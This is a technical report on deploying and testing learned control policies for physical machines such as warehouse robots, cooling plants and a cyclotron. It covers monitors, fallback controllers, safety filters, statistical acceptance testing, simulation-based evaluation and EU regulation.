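A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, and its average detection time is the average time to an alarm in the failed runs it catches. Lowering the alarm threshold makes alarms earlier but produces more false ones. A monitor that catches only one failure in ten can still have an excellent detection time if it catches those failures very early, so buyers also need to know what share of failures it catches.

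Even a low false-alarm rate per step can produce many false alarms per hour. Suppose a monitor on the warehouse robot wrongly raises an alarm in one step out of 10,000. At 50 steps a second, the robot takes 180,000 steps an hour, so the technician gets 18 false alarms an hour. If the robot fails once every eight hours, there are 144 false alarms for each real failure, and the technician will probably start clearing alarms without checking them. If the errors are independent, 26% of successful one-minute runs would include at least one false alarm.

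One way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarming steps in a row. Requiring two would reduce them to one every 23 days if errors were independent, but errors usually come in groups because a patch of glare, for example, can last a second, or 50 steps. Requiring more steps also delays real alarms. If ten are required, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 27 cm before the alarm. It may be better to match the response to the score, so that a mild warning only slows the robot down.

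Even a correct alarm may not be worth acting on. *RESCUE* (2026) restores the robot and policy to a saved state and compares what it takes to complete the task after different interventions. Suppose an alarm means a 60% chance that the robot will drop a bin, and cleaning up takes three minutes. Carrying on then loses 108 seconds on average. If calling a person takes two minutes, ignoring the alarm saves time on average, even though the alarm is right more often than not. This comparison counts only time, so it would not be enough if the bin could fall on someone.

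### Switching to a simpler controller

In the *Simplex* arrangement, the learned policy normally controls the machine, but a *fallback controller* can replace it. The fallback is simpler and better understood, but usually performs worse. A switching rule determines which controller's commands reach the motors.

The rule has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the warehouse robot's fallback is to brake at 1 metre per second squared. From 1.5 metres per second, it needs 1.13 metres to stop, plus the 7 cm it may travel before responding, so it has to switch at least 1.2 metres from an obstacle. If a heavy load halves the deceleration, a robot that switches at 1.2 metres hits the obstacle at about 1.1 metres per second.

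The designers therefore need to know the machine's speed, its distance from obstacles and its worst permitted braking. They don't need to know how the policy works, as long as they allow for the worst command it could send before the next check. So a team can replace the policy without redoing the safety analysis of the fallback, which is the main attraction of Simplex.

A wheeled robot can brake to a stop, but a walking humanoid falls if its power is cut. A stratospheric balloon can't stop at all, because it drifts with the wind and steers only by rising or sinking to a different air current. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes how Loon, which provided internet access from such balloons, put a safety layer around its learned controller.

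For a building's cooling system, the natural fallback is the existing controller. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a policy that chose 12 settings for a plant of chillers, pumps and cooling towers every five minutes. The plant's rule-based controller ran by default, and the policy took over only when an operator at Trane, the building-management company, flipped a switch. Control returned to the rule-based controller automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce any settings. The developers or operators could also turn the policy off if its choices made them uneasy. After a manual shutdown, an operator had to flip the switch again before the policy could resume.

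A milder first response is to undo the last command. *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2* (Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach on a cyclotron, a particle accelerator in which protons spiral outwards, at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland. The policy adjusted magnets and an accelerating voltage every ten seconds. An *interlock*, or automatic protective response, began if the phase measurements became invalid, too many protons were lost or the extracted current moved more than 20% from its normal value. The system first returned to the last valid settings, with a small change to avoid repeating the same problem. If that failed, it took control from the policy and waited in a safe mode until the current had been steady for at least 40 seconds. A falling robot can't recover this way, because repeating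 its last good command doesn't restore its balance.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A *safety filter* leaves the policy in control but corrects any dangerous command. It solves

$$u_t = \arg\min_{u \in \mathcal{A}} \|u - a_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s_t, u) \in \mathcal{K},$$

where $a_t$ is the policy's command, $u_t$ is the command sent to the motors, $f$ is a model that predicts the next state, and $\mathcal{K}$ is the set of safe states. If the policy's command is already safe, it passes through unchanged.

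For the warehouse robot, a state could count as safe if the robot can stop before the nearest obstacle. Ignoring delays, if the robot's braking deceleration is $b$ and the obstacle is at distance $d$, its speed $v$ must satisfy $v \le \sqrt{2bd}$. With $b$ at 1 metre per second squared, the limit is 1.41 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, and 1 metre per second at half a metre. If the policy outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second when the robot is 1 metre away, the filter reduces the speed to 1.41 and does not change the steering.

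From every state in the safe set $\mathcal{K}$, at least one permitted command must lead to another state in $\mathcal{K}$. This excludes some states in which the robot isn't touching anything. When a robot is 10 cm from a shelf and moving towards it at 1.5 metres per second, for example, no command can prevent the crash. Finding $\mathcal{K}$ is hard for complicated machines. A robot with 12 joints has 12 angles and 12 speeds, and checking ten values of each would mean $10^{24}$ combinations. Engineers therefore often settle for an approximate set, and a cautious approximation makes the machine slower than it needs to be.

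A filter also requires more information about the machine than Simplex does, because it needs a model of what any command would do, while Simplex needs only the conditions from which one known controller can recover. Designers can allow for errors in the model by requiring the next state to remain safe for every error up to a chosen size. If that size is too large, the filter may stop the robot from entering a narrow aisle. Both methods also depend on an accurate estimate of the current state. If the depth camera misses a glass door, the policy, the switching rule and the filter may all use the same wrong distance, so an independent sensor such as a bumper is useful.

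Luo and colleagues built a similar filter into the policy itself. At each decision, it generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks then predicted the effects on energy use and on 24 measured quantities, such as water temperature. The policy discarded a combination if

$$\mu + \sigma > c,$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction of a quantity, $\sigma$ is their disagreement and $c$ is its upper limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the best energy prediction, after a penalty for disagreement. The policy could guarantee the fixed limits, but the predicted ones were only as reliable as the networks. Sometimes the limits conflicted and no combination remained. The same can happen to any filter whose safe set or model is wrong, so a filter needs a fallback controller too.

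Designers can avoid some of these problems by giving the policy a smaller job. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) calls the handling of constraints in reinforcement learning immature, but describes tuning PID controllers, the simple feedback controllers that most factories already use, as one promising use. The PID controller still operates the valves while the policy adjusts a few of its settings. Bad settings can still make the controller unstable, so engineers have to limit which ones the policy can choose.

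### Handing over to a person

People react too slowly to be the fallback for fast failures. If a supervisor needs five seconds to notice and understand an alarm, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 7.5 metres in that time. An automatic controller therefore has to make the robot safe first, and the supervisor can then work out what to do.

The supervisor also takes over at a difficult moment, because easy situations don't cause alarms, and gets less practice as the policy improves. If an alarm shows only "fault", the supervisor has to work out what happened, so the display should show which reading triggered the alarm and what the robot was trying to do. The controls can also cause problems if the supervisor takes over with the joystick centred while the robot is moving at full speed, because the command drops to zero at once and the load may slide off.

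Handing control back to the policy takes just as much care. In the first section's example, once the technician has pushed the robot clear, the robot's position estimate may be out of date. An adaptive policy may also have the push in its recent history and respond as if the floor were slippery. Before the robot moves again, it needs to re-estimate its position and clear that history.

In slow systems, one controller's effects can last long into the next one's turn, so Luo and colleagues left out the two hours of data after each switch between the policy and the old rules.

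### When the machine changes

Cooling plants show both gradual and sudden drift. Luo and colleagues describe how mineral scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years, and how thermometers slowly lose their calibration. Repairs cause sudden changes, because cleaning a heat exchanger restores its efficiency at once and recalibrating a thermometer shifts all its readings.

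A correct repair can make a policy choose the wrong settings. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The policy learned that it could safely set the chiller to 47°F. If a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, that setting would have produced water 2°F above the limit. The team retrained the policy's networks daily, which might have fixed the error fairly soon, but each day added only about 300 new measurements.

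At the cyclotron, drift appeared within one night. Haj Tahar and colleagues trained a policy during the day, then left it in control without updating its network. In a configuration where protons made 74 turns before leaving the machine, beam losses rose gradually but stayed too low to trigger an interlock. About 30 minutes of retraining the next day brought the losses back to nearly zero.

The target score may have contributed to the drift. For the 74-turn run, the team counted the beam as well tuned when the reward was above −0.08. For two later configurations, the team used a stricter target of −0.06, and losses stayed low. The configurations also differed in other ways, so these runs don't establish what caused the drift. The drift is still a reason for operators to watch trends as well as alarms.

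Retraining can introduce new faults. Luo and colleagues' early networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions barely depended on the settings the networks were supposed to help choose, because the old controller had rarely varied many of those settings. The team wrote checks based on known physics, such as whether predicted energy use rose when a second chiller ran at low load. These checks became the main factor in deciding whether to release a new version.

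### Versions, trial runs and rollback

*RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) sets out a life cycle for learned policies in mobile phone networks, covering specification, development, running the model in service, monitoring, and safety and security. Most of this is ordinary software practice, but a policy's version includes, besides its network weights, the scaling of the sensor readings, the simulator and data used in training, the safety limits and the program that carries out the commands. At Luo and colleagues' sites, engineers changed that program several times during the experiment. The version also includes the monitor's thresholds, because a faster policy may set off alarms tuned for a slower one.

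Teams can first run a new version of the policy on live sensor readings and record the commands it would give, while the old version controls the machine. This reveals crashes, missed deadlines and strange commands at little risk. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their policy's choices with those of the old controller and found several cases where unnecessarily strict limits had ruled out good settings.

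A trial in which the new policy doesn't control the robot can't show what would happen if it did. If the old policy turns left around a pallet and the new one would have turned right, the next camera image still comes from the left. The new policy therefore has to take control eventually, perhaps first on one robot, at low speed and with someone nearby.

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version of a policy when a new one does badly. It works only if the team has kept the old policy with its settings and thresholds, and if that policy still suits the machine. For example, a policy trained for a worn wheel may not suit the machine after a technician fits a new wheel.

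Learning during operation makes version control harder. The robot company Humanoid says that *KinetIQ Ascend*, its method for training on real robots, automatically turns each supervisor's correction into a training signal. This makes good use of corrections that supervisors would make anyway. But if the policy changes after every correction, a failure rate measured last week may no longer apply to the current policy.

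### Repair time matters as much as failure rate

*Availability* is the share of time for which a machine is ready to work:

$$A = \frac{\text{uptime}}{\text{uptime} + \text{repair time}}.$$

Suppose one policy fails after every 8 hours of running and needs a specialist for 2 hours each time. It is available for 8 of every 10 hours, or 80% of the time. Another fails after every hour of running, but anyone on site can reset it in 2 minutes, so it is available for 60 of every 62 minutes, or 97% of the time. Over 24 hours, the first policy needs nearly five hours of a specialist's time, while the second needs about 46 minutes from someone with little training.

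The second policy's advantage depends on someone being nearby. If help takes ten minutes to arrive, its availability falls to 83%. The same delay lowers the first policy's availability only slightly, to 79%. False alarms also reduce availability. A robot that never failed but stopped for 18 false alarms in each hour of running, with a 2-minute reset each time, would be available only 62.5% of the time.

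Availability also doesn't measure how often the work stops. If failures are equally likely at any moment, the first policy has a 69% chance of completing a three-hour job without interruption, and the second has a 5% chance. Frequent short stops may be fine for carrying bins but unacceptable for a chemical process that must restart after each one.

### Longer deployments

Lawrence and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning had rarely been tested on physical process equipment. Accounts of longer deployments are useful when they report the duration, the interventions and a baseline, but few report all three.

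| Deployment | Duration | Interventions | Baseline | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclotron, 2025 | 11 days and a set-up day, with overnight runs of about 12 hours | No interlocks overnight | Operators' set-up times only | Haj Tahar and colleagues |
| Cooling, two sites | 3 months each | No count | Rule-based controller on alternate days | Luo and colleagues |
| Balloons over the Pacific | 39 days, nearly 3,000 flight hours | No count | Loon's earlier controller | Candido |
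| Figure 02 robots at BMW, 2025 | 11 months, over 1,250 hours of running | No count | None | Humanoid, summarising Figure's results |

The cyclotron policy ran overnight in three configurations while the team occasionally disturbed the settings on purpose. In training, five runs took between 0.9 and 5.8 hours to produce a reliable policy and triggered 88 interlocks, only seven of them after the policy had become reliable. Operators usually changed configurations faster, in 9 to 47 minutes and with at most seven interlocks. Haj Tahar and colleagues say they weren't trying to replace operators during set-up. They don't report an overnight run without the policy, so it isn't clear how much drift the policy prevented.

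The team also tested a policy trained at 20 microamps on beams of up to 800 microamps, for about an hour and a half. The paper reports no interlocks in these tests, but also reports that some occurred while the team was resetting the machine, before the policy could act. After narrowing the range of settings and the size of each adjustment, the team could continue without retraining the policy.

The cooling experiments have the strongest baseline in the table. Luo and colleagues alternated controllers daily and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The policy used 9% less energy at a university and 13% less in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Savings might be larger against an average plant, because Trane's rules had been improved before the tests. But the policy was in control for only about half of each three-month test, and nobody can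 calculate its availability without a count of fallbacks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

The survey found no public primary source confirming that Google's better-known data-centre cooling controller used reinforcement learning, so it doesn't count that system as a confirmed case. Luo and colleagues, who include Google staff, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one used there.

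Loon's first test, over Peru in July 2019, compared one balloon under the learned controller with a nearby balloon under the old one. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, says that both flew without human intervention and that the balloon under the learned controller stayed closer to its target. In the 39-day Pacific test, balloons under the learned controller spent more time within 50 km of their target and used less power. That test logged nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. Loon then moved the controller into normal operations, but the company closed in 2021, so its service record provides limited evidence about long-term maintenance.

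For robots in commercial service, the available figures come mostly from developers. The company Humanoid, for example, reports that a few days of reinforcement learning raised its robots' success rate from 78% to 99% at lifting containers with both arms, and from 80% to 98% at handing over items from a cluttered container.

The longest robot deployment in the table is by Figure, a competitor, whose Figure 02 robots worked at BMW's Spartanburg plant. According to Humanoid's summary, they worked 10-hour shifts and handled over 90,000 parts, or about 72 per running hour. A single robot working one such shift every weekday for 11 months would run for about 2,400 hours, roughly twice the reported running time. The summary doesn't include the planned hours, so we can't tell how much of the difference was downtime. It also doesn't include how often people stepped in. At 72 parts an hour, even a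 robot with a 99% success rate would fail about once every 83 minutes.

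## How much testing is enough before deployment?

A team preparing to release a policy needs an acceptance criterion, which states what the policy must achieve before anyone relies on it. The criterion needs four parts: the *operating envelope* (the conditions in which the owner may run the machine), a performance measure, a threshold for that measure, and a confidence level, which sets how strong the evidence must be. The team should fix all four before testing, because if it sets the threshold afterwards, it can choose one the policy already meets.

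The criteria below are a constructed example for the warehouse robot, all at 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Operating envelope | Measure | Threshold | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Wheel wear of 0 to 3 mm, loads up to 40 kg, dry floor | Share of trips that don't deliver the bin | At most 5% | 59 trips |
| Generalisation | New warehouses with aisles at least 1.5 m wide | Share of warehouses where the robot misses the 5% target | At most 20% | 14 warehouses |
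| Operability | Any stop in an aisle, technician with an hour's training | Share of stops the technician can't clear in five minutes | At most 10% | 29 stops |

The generalisation row counts warehouses instead of trips, because even a thousand trips in one warehouse test the robot in only that warehouse. The team also needs 59 clean trips in each warehouse to show that the robot meets the delivery target there, or 826 trips in all. A criterion for collisions with people would need a threshold far below 5%.

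### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of trials and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 15 out of 15 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 18%. A policy that fails more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. The catamaran had this record on the water in most of its test conditions, so its failure rate in those conditions could still be fairly high.

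A team needs 2,995 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At five minutes each, those trials take about 250 hours of driving. If the robot fails once, the team needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails once in 2,000 trips fails half as often as the criterion allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a failure. A test that allows five failures in about 10,500 trips gives the same protection against bad policies, and this policy would pass it 57% of the time, so the extra trials benefit the developer more than the buyer.

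### Is 90% better than 80%?

Suppose policy A succeeds in 40 of 50 trials and policy B in 45 of 50. The 95% interval for B's true success rate minus A's runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so A may be the better policy. If both policies had a true success rate of 85%, their measured rates would still differ by at least 10 points in about one such comparison in five.

If two policies have true success rates of 80% and 90%, a comparison with 50 trials each will detect the difference less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 200 trials for each policy.

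Starting both policies from the same 50 positions can help, because testers can then ignore the positions where both succeed or both fail. But even if B completed every trial that A completed and five more, the difference could be due to chance. If the two policies were equally good, five differing trials would all favour the same policy 1 time in 16. Many of the real-robot comparisons earlier in this report used fewer than 50 trials per policy, so small differences in those results deserve little weight.

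### Deciding when to stop

Robot trials happen one at a time, and testers naturally look at the results as they come in. But an ordinary statistical test assumes that the number of trials is fixed in advance and the results are tested only once. If a team tests after 50 trials, finds nothing conclusive, runs 50 more and tests again, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, it is about 14%.

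A *sequential test* is designed for checking the results repeatedly as they come in. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces one, called STEP, for comparing two policies. The testers first choose the false-positive rate they will accept and the largest number of trials they can run. After each pair of trials, one with each policy, they need only the number of pairs so far and each policy's number of successes. They apply a decision rule calculated in advance to these numbers, and either declare the new policy better, declare the old one better, or continue.

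The true success rates are unknown, so the rule has to limit false positives for every pair of rates in which the new policy is no better. It also has to divide the accepted risk of a false positive across the trials. Using most of that risk early gives a quick result when one policy is much better, but leaves little for close comparisons. If the trials run out before the evidence is strong enough, the test is inconclusive.

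Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential tests, with the largest reductions when the policies perform similarly. This helps when a typical evaluation has 10 to 60 trials, but no stopping rule can distinguish two nearly equal policies in ten trials.

A team testing a single policy can use a related method based on betting. Suppose the team wants to disprove the claim that the robot succeeds at most 90% of the time. It starts with one imaginary pound and bets against the claim in every trial, so that after $n$ trials it has

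$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda\,(y_i - 0.9)\big),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, each success multiplies the money by 1.05 and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and reject the claim as soon as it has 20 pounds, however often it has looked.

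This test, which can be stopped at any time, takes 62 trials with no failures and 75 with one. A test with a fixed number of trials needs only 29 and 46, although a better choice of bets can narrow the gap. In *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, Chen and Weng (2026) add simulated results to this kind of procedure to make better use of a small number of real runs. The examples published with their note are synthetic.

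### Trials that resemble the job

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the machine will work. Snyder and colleagues state explicitly that each trial's starting conditions must be drawn independently from the same distribution.

Suppose the warehouse robot fails on 0.1% of trips by day and 2% at night, when the skylights are dark. A fifth of its work is at night, so its overall failure rate will be 0.48%. If the engineers run only 2% of their test trips at night, they will expect a rate of about 0.14%, less than a third of the true figure. They can correct the estimate by weighting day and night trips according to the real workload, but only if they recorded the time of each trip and ran enough night trips.

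Repeated trials in the same building may not be independent. Suppose the robot completes 600 trips without failure in each of five warehouses. If failures depend mainly on the building, the team has only five independent results, which are consistent with the robot failing in up to 45% of warehouses. Treating all 3,000 trips as independent would make the failure rate appear to be below 1 in 1,000.

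Each retrained version also needs its own trials. A team that retrains every day can't run 3,000 real trips for each version, which is one reason to supplement them with simulation.

### When simulated scores track real ones

Two measures are common for judging whether a simulator can stand in for real trials, and *SimFoundry* (2026) uses both. The first is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. A simulator can reach 1 even if all its scores are 20 points too high. The second is *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which measures ranking errors. For $N$ policies with real scores $x_i$ and simulated scores $y_i$, it is

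$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\; |x_i - x_j|\;\mathbf{1}\big[(y_i < y_j) \ne (x_i < x_j)\big].$$

For each policy, the formula takes the largest difference in real performance between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The penalty is therefore small when the simulator swaps two nearly equal policies and large when it ranks a bad policy above a good one.

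The table shows results from recent studies of robot arms.

| Study | Comparison | Agreement on ranking or trend | Agreement on level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DREAM* (2026) | 3 policies on each of 2 tasks | Correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, MMRV of 0 | Simulated success mostly 7 to 14 points too low |
| *MANIGUARD* (2026) | 12 combinations of policy, scene and condition, with 30 runs of each in simulation and reality | Correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success | Poor for safety |
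| *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) | 2 policies in 9 combinations of scene and task | Same policy better in 8 of 9 | One simulated score about 39 points too high |

The nearly perfect correlations in *DREAM* are based on only three points per task, one for each policy. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.98 or more about 6% of the time. *MANIGUARD* has more points, but some of its correlation may come from the simulator correctly showing which scenes are harder, which doesn't help a team choose between policies. It also found that one policy opened a drawer only after knocking an object over, both in simulation and in the real world. Knowing about that fault may help an engineer fix the policy more than the correlation would.

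In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the simulator picked the better policy in eight of nine comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well only 2% of the time, but with nine comparisons, the simulator's long-run accuracy could still be as low as 52%. In the comparison it got wrong, the first policy succeeded in 40% of real trials and 37.5% of simulated ones, and the second in 35% and 73.75%. The real success rates are close enough that the real ranking could itself be wrong. MMRV would record only the 5-point difference between the real rates, although the simulator overestimated the second policy's success rate by almost 39 points.

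Some learned simulators predict what the camera will show next. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used one to test four kinds of policy on four tasks, including rope routing and sweeping up a pile, with 20 starting positions per task. It reports strong correlations with real performance. But the starting positions came from the range the simulator was trained on, and the comparison included half-trained versions of the policies. Half-trained and finished policies usually differ widely in performance, so a high correlation is easier to achieve than it would be among several good candidates for release.

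### When simulated rankings mislead

A simulator ranks policies correctly if its errors affect all of them about equally. *AutoEval* (2025) compared real results with those from SIMPLER, a set of detailed simulated copies of real test scenes, and found cases where the differences between simulation and reality affected some policies more than others, so the rankings disagreed. Simulators also often can't reproduce cloth and liquids well enough for a reliable test.

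The evidence for a simulator may also cover much less than the simulator does. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) turns videos of robots into simulated test scenes, but checked its rankings against reality on only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two models succeeded in both simulation and reality, and a third failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy, since the third model couldn't grasp the carrot and the other two could.

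Picking the best of many versions by simulated score can favour policies that exploit the simulator's errors, just as training can. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulation and reality can make a rising simulated score a poor guide to real improvement. Its approach is to generate many varied scenes for a single task, so that a policy can't score well by suiting only one of them. A team should also repeat its comparison of simulated and real results after extended tuning, since a correlation measured on the original policies may no longer hold for the tuned ones.

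### Combining simulated and real trials

If a simulator's errors are consistent, a few real trials can measure them and many simulated trials can do the rest. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this with a statistical method called *prediction-powered inference*. The testers draw a large set of environments and pick $n$ of them at random for real trials. They simulate those $n$ as well, along with the remaining $N$, and calculate

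$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big),$$

where $f$ is the simulated result and $Y$ the real one. The first term is the average simulated score. The second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation in the environments that had both.

In a hypothetical example, a policy succeeds in 92% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 further environments, it succeeds 45 times in simulation and 40 times in reality, a gap of 10 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from 92% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 82%.

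The precision of this estimate depends on how often the simulated and real results match on individual trials. If they differ in only five of the 50, the 95% margin is about 8.5 points either way, compared with 11 for the real trials alone. If they differ in 15, ten one way and five the other, the averages are the same as before but the margin grows to 15 points, which is worse than using the real trials alone. Giving the simulated scores less weight avoids most of this loss but gives up most of the possible gain. A simulator that predicts averages well, as the catamaran's did, may therefore add little here unless it also predicts which runs will fail.

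*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the method to delicate robot-arm tasks and builds its confidence interval from two others, one for the simulated average and one for the correction. It assigns about nine tenths of the permitted error to the correction, so at 95% confidence the correction's interval may miss the true value 4.5% of the time and the simulated average's interval 0.5%. The split is uneven because the correction relies on few real trials and would otherwise have a very wide interval, while simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers. The final interval's lower limit is the sum of the two lower limits, and its upper limit is the sum of the two upper limits.

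### Searching for rare failures

Testing can be slow even in simulation when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a simulated Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 runs out of 10,000. At that rate, it takes an average of about 2,800 runs to see one failure and 280,000 to see 100.

*Importance sampling* runs more trials where failures are likely, then corrects for having done so. If scenario $s$ has probability $p(s)$ in normal use and the testers choose it with probability $q(s)$, each failure counts with weight $p(s)/q(s)$:

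$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(s_i)}{q(s_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure in } s_i].$$

Suppose 1% of the warehouse robot's trips cross a wet ramp, where it fails 3% of the time, and it never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 3 in 10,000, so 2,000 ordinary trials would produce 0.6 failures on average. If the testers instead draw 1,000 trials from normal use and run the other 1,000 over the wet ramp, they would expect about 30 failures. Each counts as 0.02 of a failure, so the estimate is still 3 in 10,000 but much less uncertain.

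The half taken from normal use is there in case the testers are wrong about where failures happen. Without it, they would never find a failure on a dry floor. It also limits the weight of any failure to 2, although one dry-floor failure would still more than quadruple the estimate in this example. Importance sampling is therefore most precise when the testers already know roughly where the policy fails.

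*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) describes a program that finds those places automatically. It updates a statistical model after each test to predict which starting states are likely to lead to failure, and concentrates further tests there. It mixes these tests with ordinary draws, as in the ramp example, and calculates an upper limit on the true failure probability.

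*StressDream* (2026) searches for failures by steering a video-prediction network towards bad outcomes of the robot's planned actions. It predicted failure for some recorded runs that had succeeded. These predictions are not necessarily errors, because the robot may have been lucky, as when a cup stays upright after a careless movement. The share of steered predictions that end badly is not a failure rate, so the method is better suited to listing situations for engineers to test.

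Testers learn the failure rate of the simulated machine, whichever search method they use. They still need real trials to find failures whose causes the simulator doesn't model.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and covers products such as the warehouse robot. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and assess the probability and severity of harm. If the machine has "self-evolving behaviour", the assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended changes in that behaviour.

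Several of the regulation's detailed requirements correspond to the three properties in this report. Control systems must withstand the intended operating stresses and outside influences, which is close to robustness. Self-evolving systems must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, so the regulation limits where the machine may operate instead of requiring it to generalise. The operability requirements are the most specific. An emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. People must be able to correct a self-evolving machine at all times. The manufacturer must also enable a log of safety-software versions, which is kept for five years, and, for self-evolving machines, a record of safety-related decisions, which is kept for one year.

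According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, as well as machines with such systems built in. This requirement applies only if the component has a safety function. A learned system that detects people and triggers the brake could therefore fall under it, while a policy that only chooses a route might not if a conventional brake provides the protection.

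The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a policy that keeps learning after deployment, but it is less clear whether it covers one with fixed weights. The section on control systems also gives no failure rate, number of trials or confidence level.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is no more precise. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but does not specify which disturbances a system must tolerate or to what degree.

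In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

The same amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. Instead, the European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the requirements of the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a robot manufacturer can read the general requirements but not the final rules for its own products.

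Aviation regulators ask questions closer to the acceptance criteria above. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) calls for evidence that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain". It suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, how the developer has checked robustness and generalisation, and how the operator will detect declining performance. It also warns that putting a person in the loop is not enough if that person's role is unrealistic. EASA leaves the numbers to later work. In June, it released draft guidance (EASA, 2026) that extends its framework to reinforcement learning, with comments due by 12 August.

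Aviation's general target for systems on large aeroplanes is that a catastrophic failure should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. No team could test a learned controller for that long, so the safety case would have to rest largely on the design of the system around it, including a fallback that engineers can analyse.

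## How do the three requirements trade against one another?

Most of the conflicts between robustness, generalisation and operability appear even in a controller with a single adjustable number. In this constructed example, the warehouse robot has drifted to one side of an aisle. At step $t$ it is a distance $x_t$ from the middle, and it steers back with a correction $u_t$ proportional to that distance:

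$$x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t.$$

The designers choose the gain $k$. How strongly the robot responds to a correction is $b$, which depends on the robot's load, its tyres and the floor. The nominal value of $b$ is 1, but the true value could be from 0.5 to 2.5. Substituting one equation into the other gives $x_{t+1} = (1 - bk)\,x_t$, so each step multiplies the size of the error by $|1 - bk|$.

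### One gain for every floor

Designers who trust the nominal value choose $k = 1$, which removes the whole error in one step when $b$ is 1. But when $b$ is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, so the robot swings wider at every step until it hits a shelf.

Designers can protect against the worst case by choosing the gain that minimises the largest value of $|1 - bk|$. The largest value always occurs at one end of the range, so the best gain makes the two ends equal: $1 - 0.5k = 2.5k - 1$, which gives $k = 2/3$. At most two thirds of the error then remains after each step for any $b$ in the range. But at $b = 1$, a third of the error remains after each step, whereas the nominal design removed all of it.

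Domain randomisation minimises an average instead. If every $b$ in the range is equally likely, the mean squared error after one step is lowest at

$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{\mathbb{E}[b^2]} = \frac{1.5}{2.583} \approx 0.58.$$

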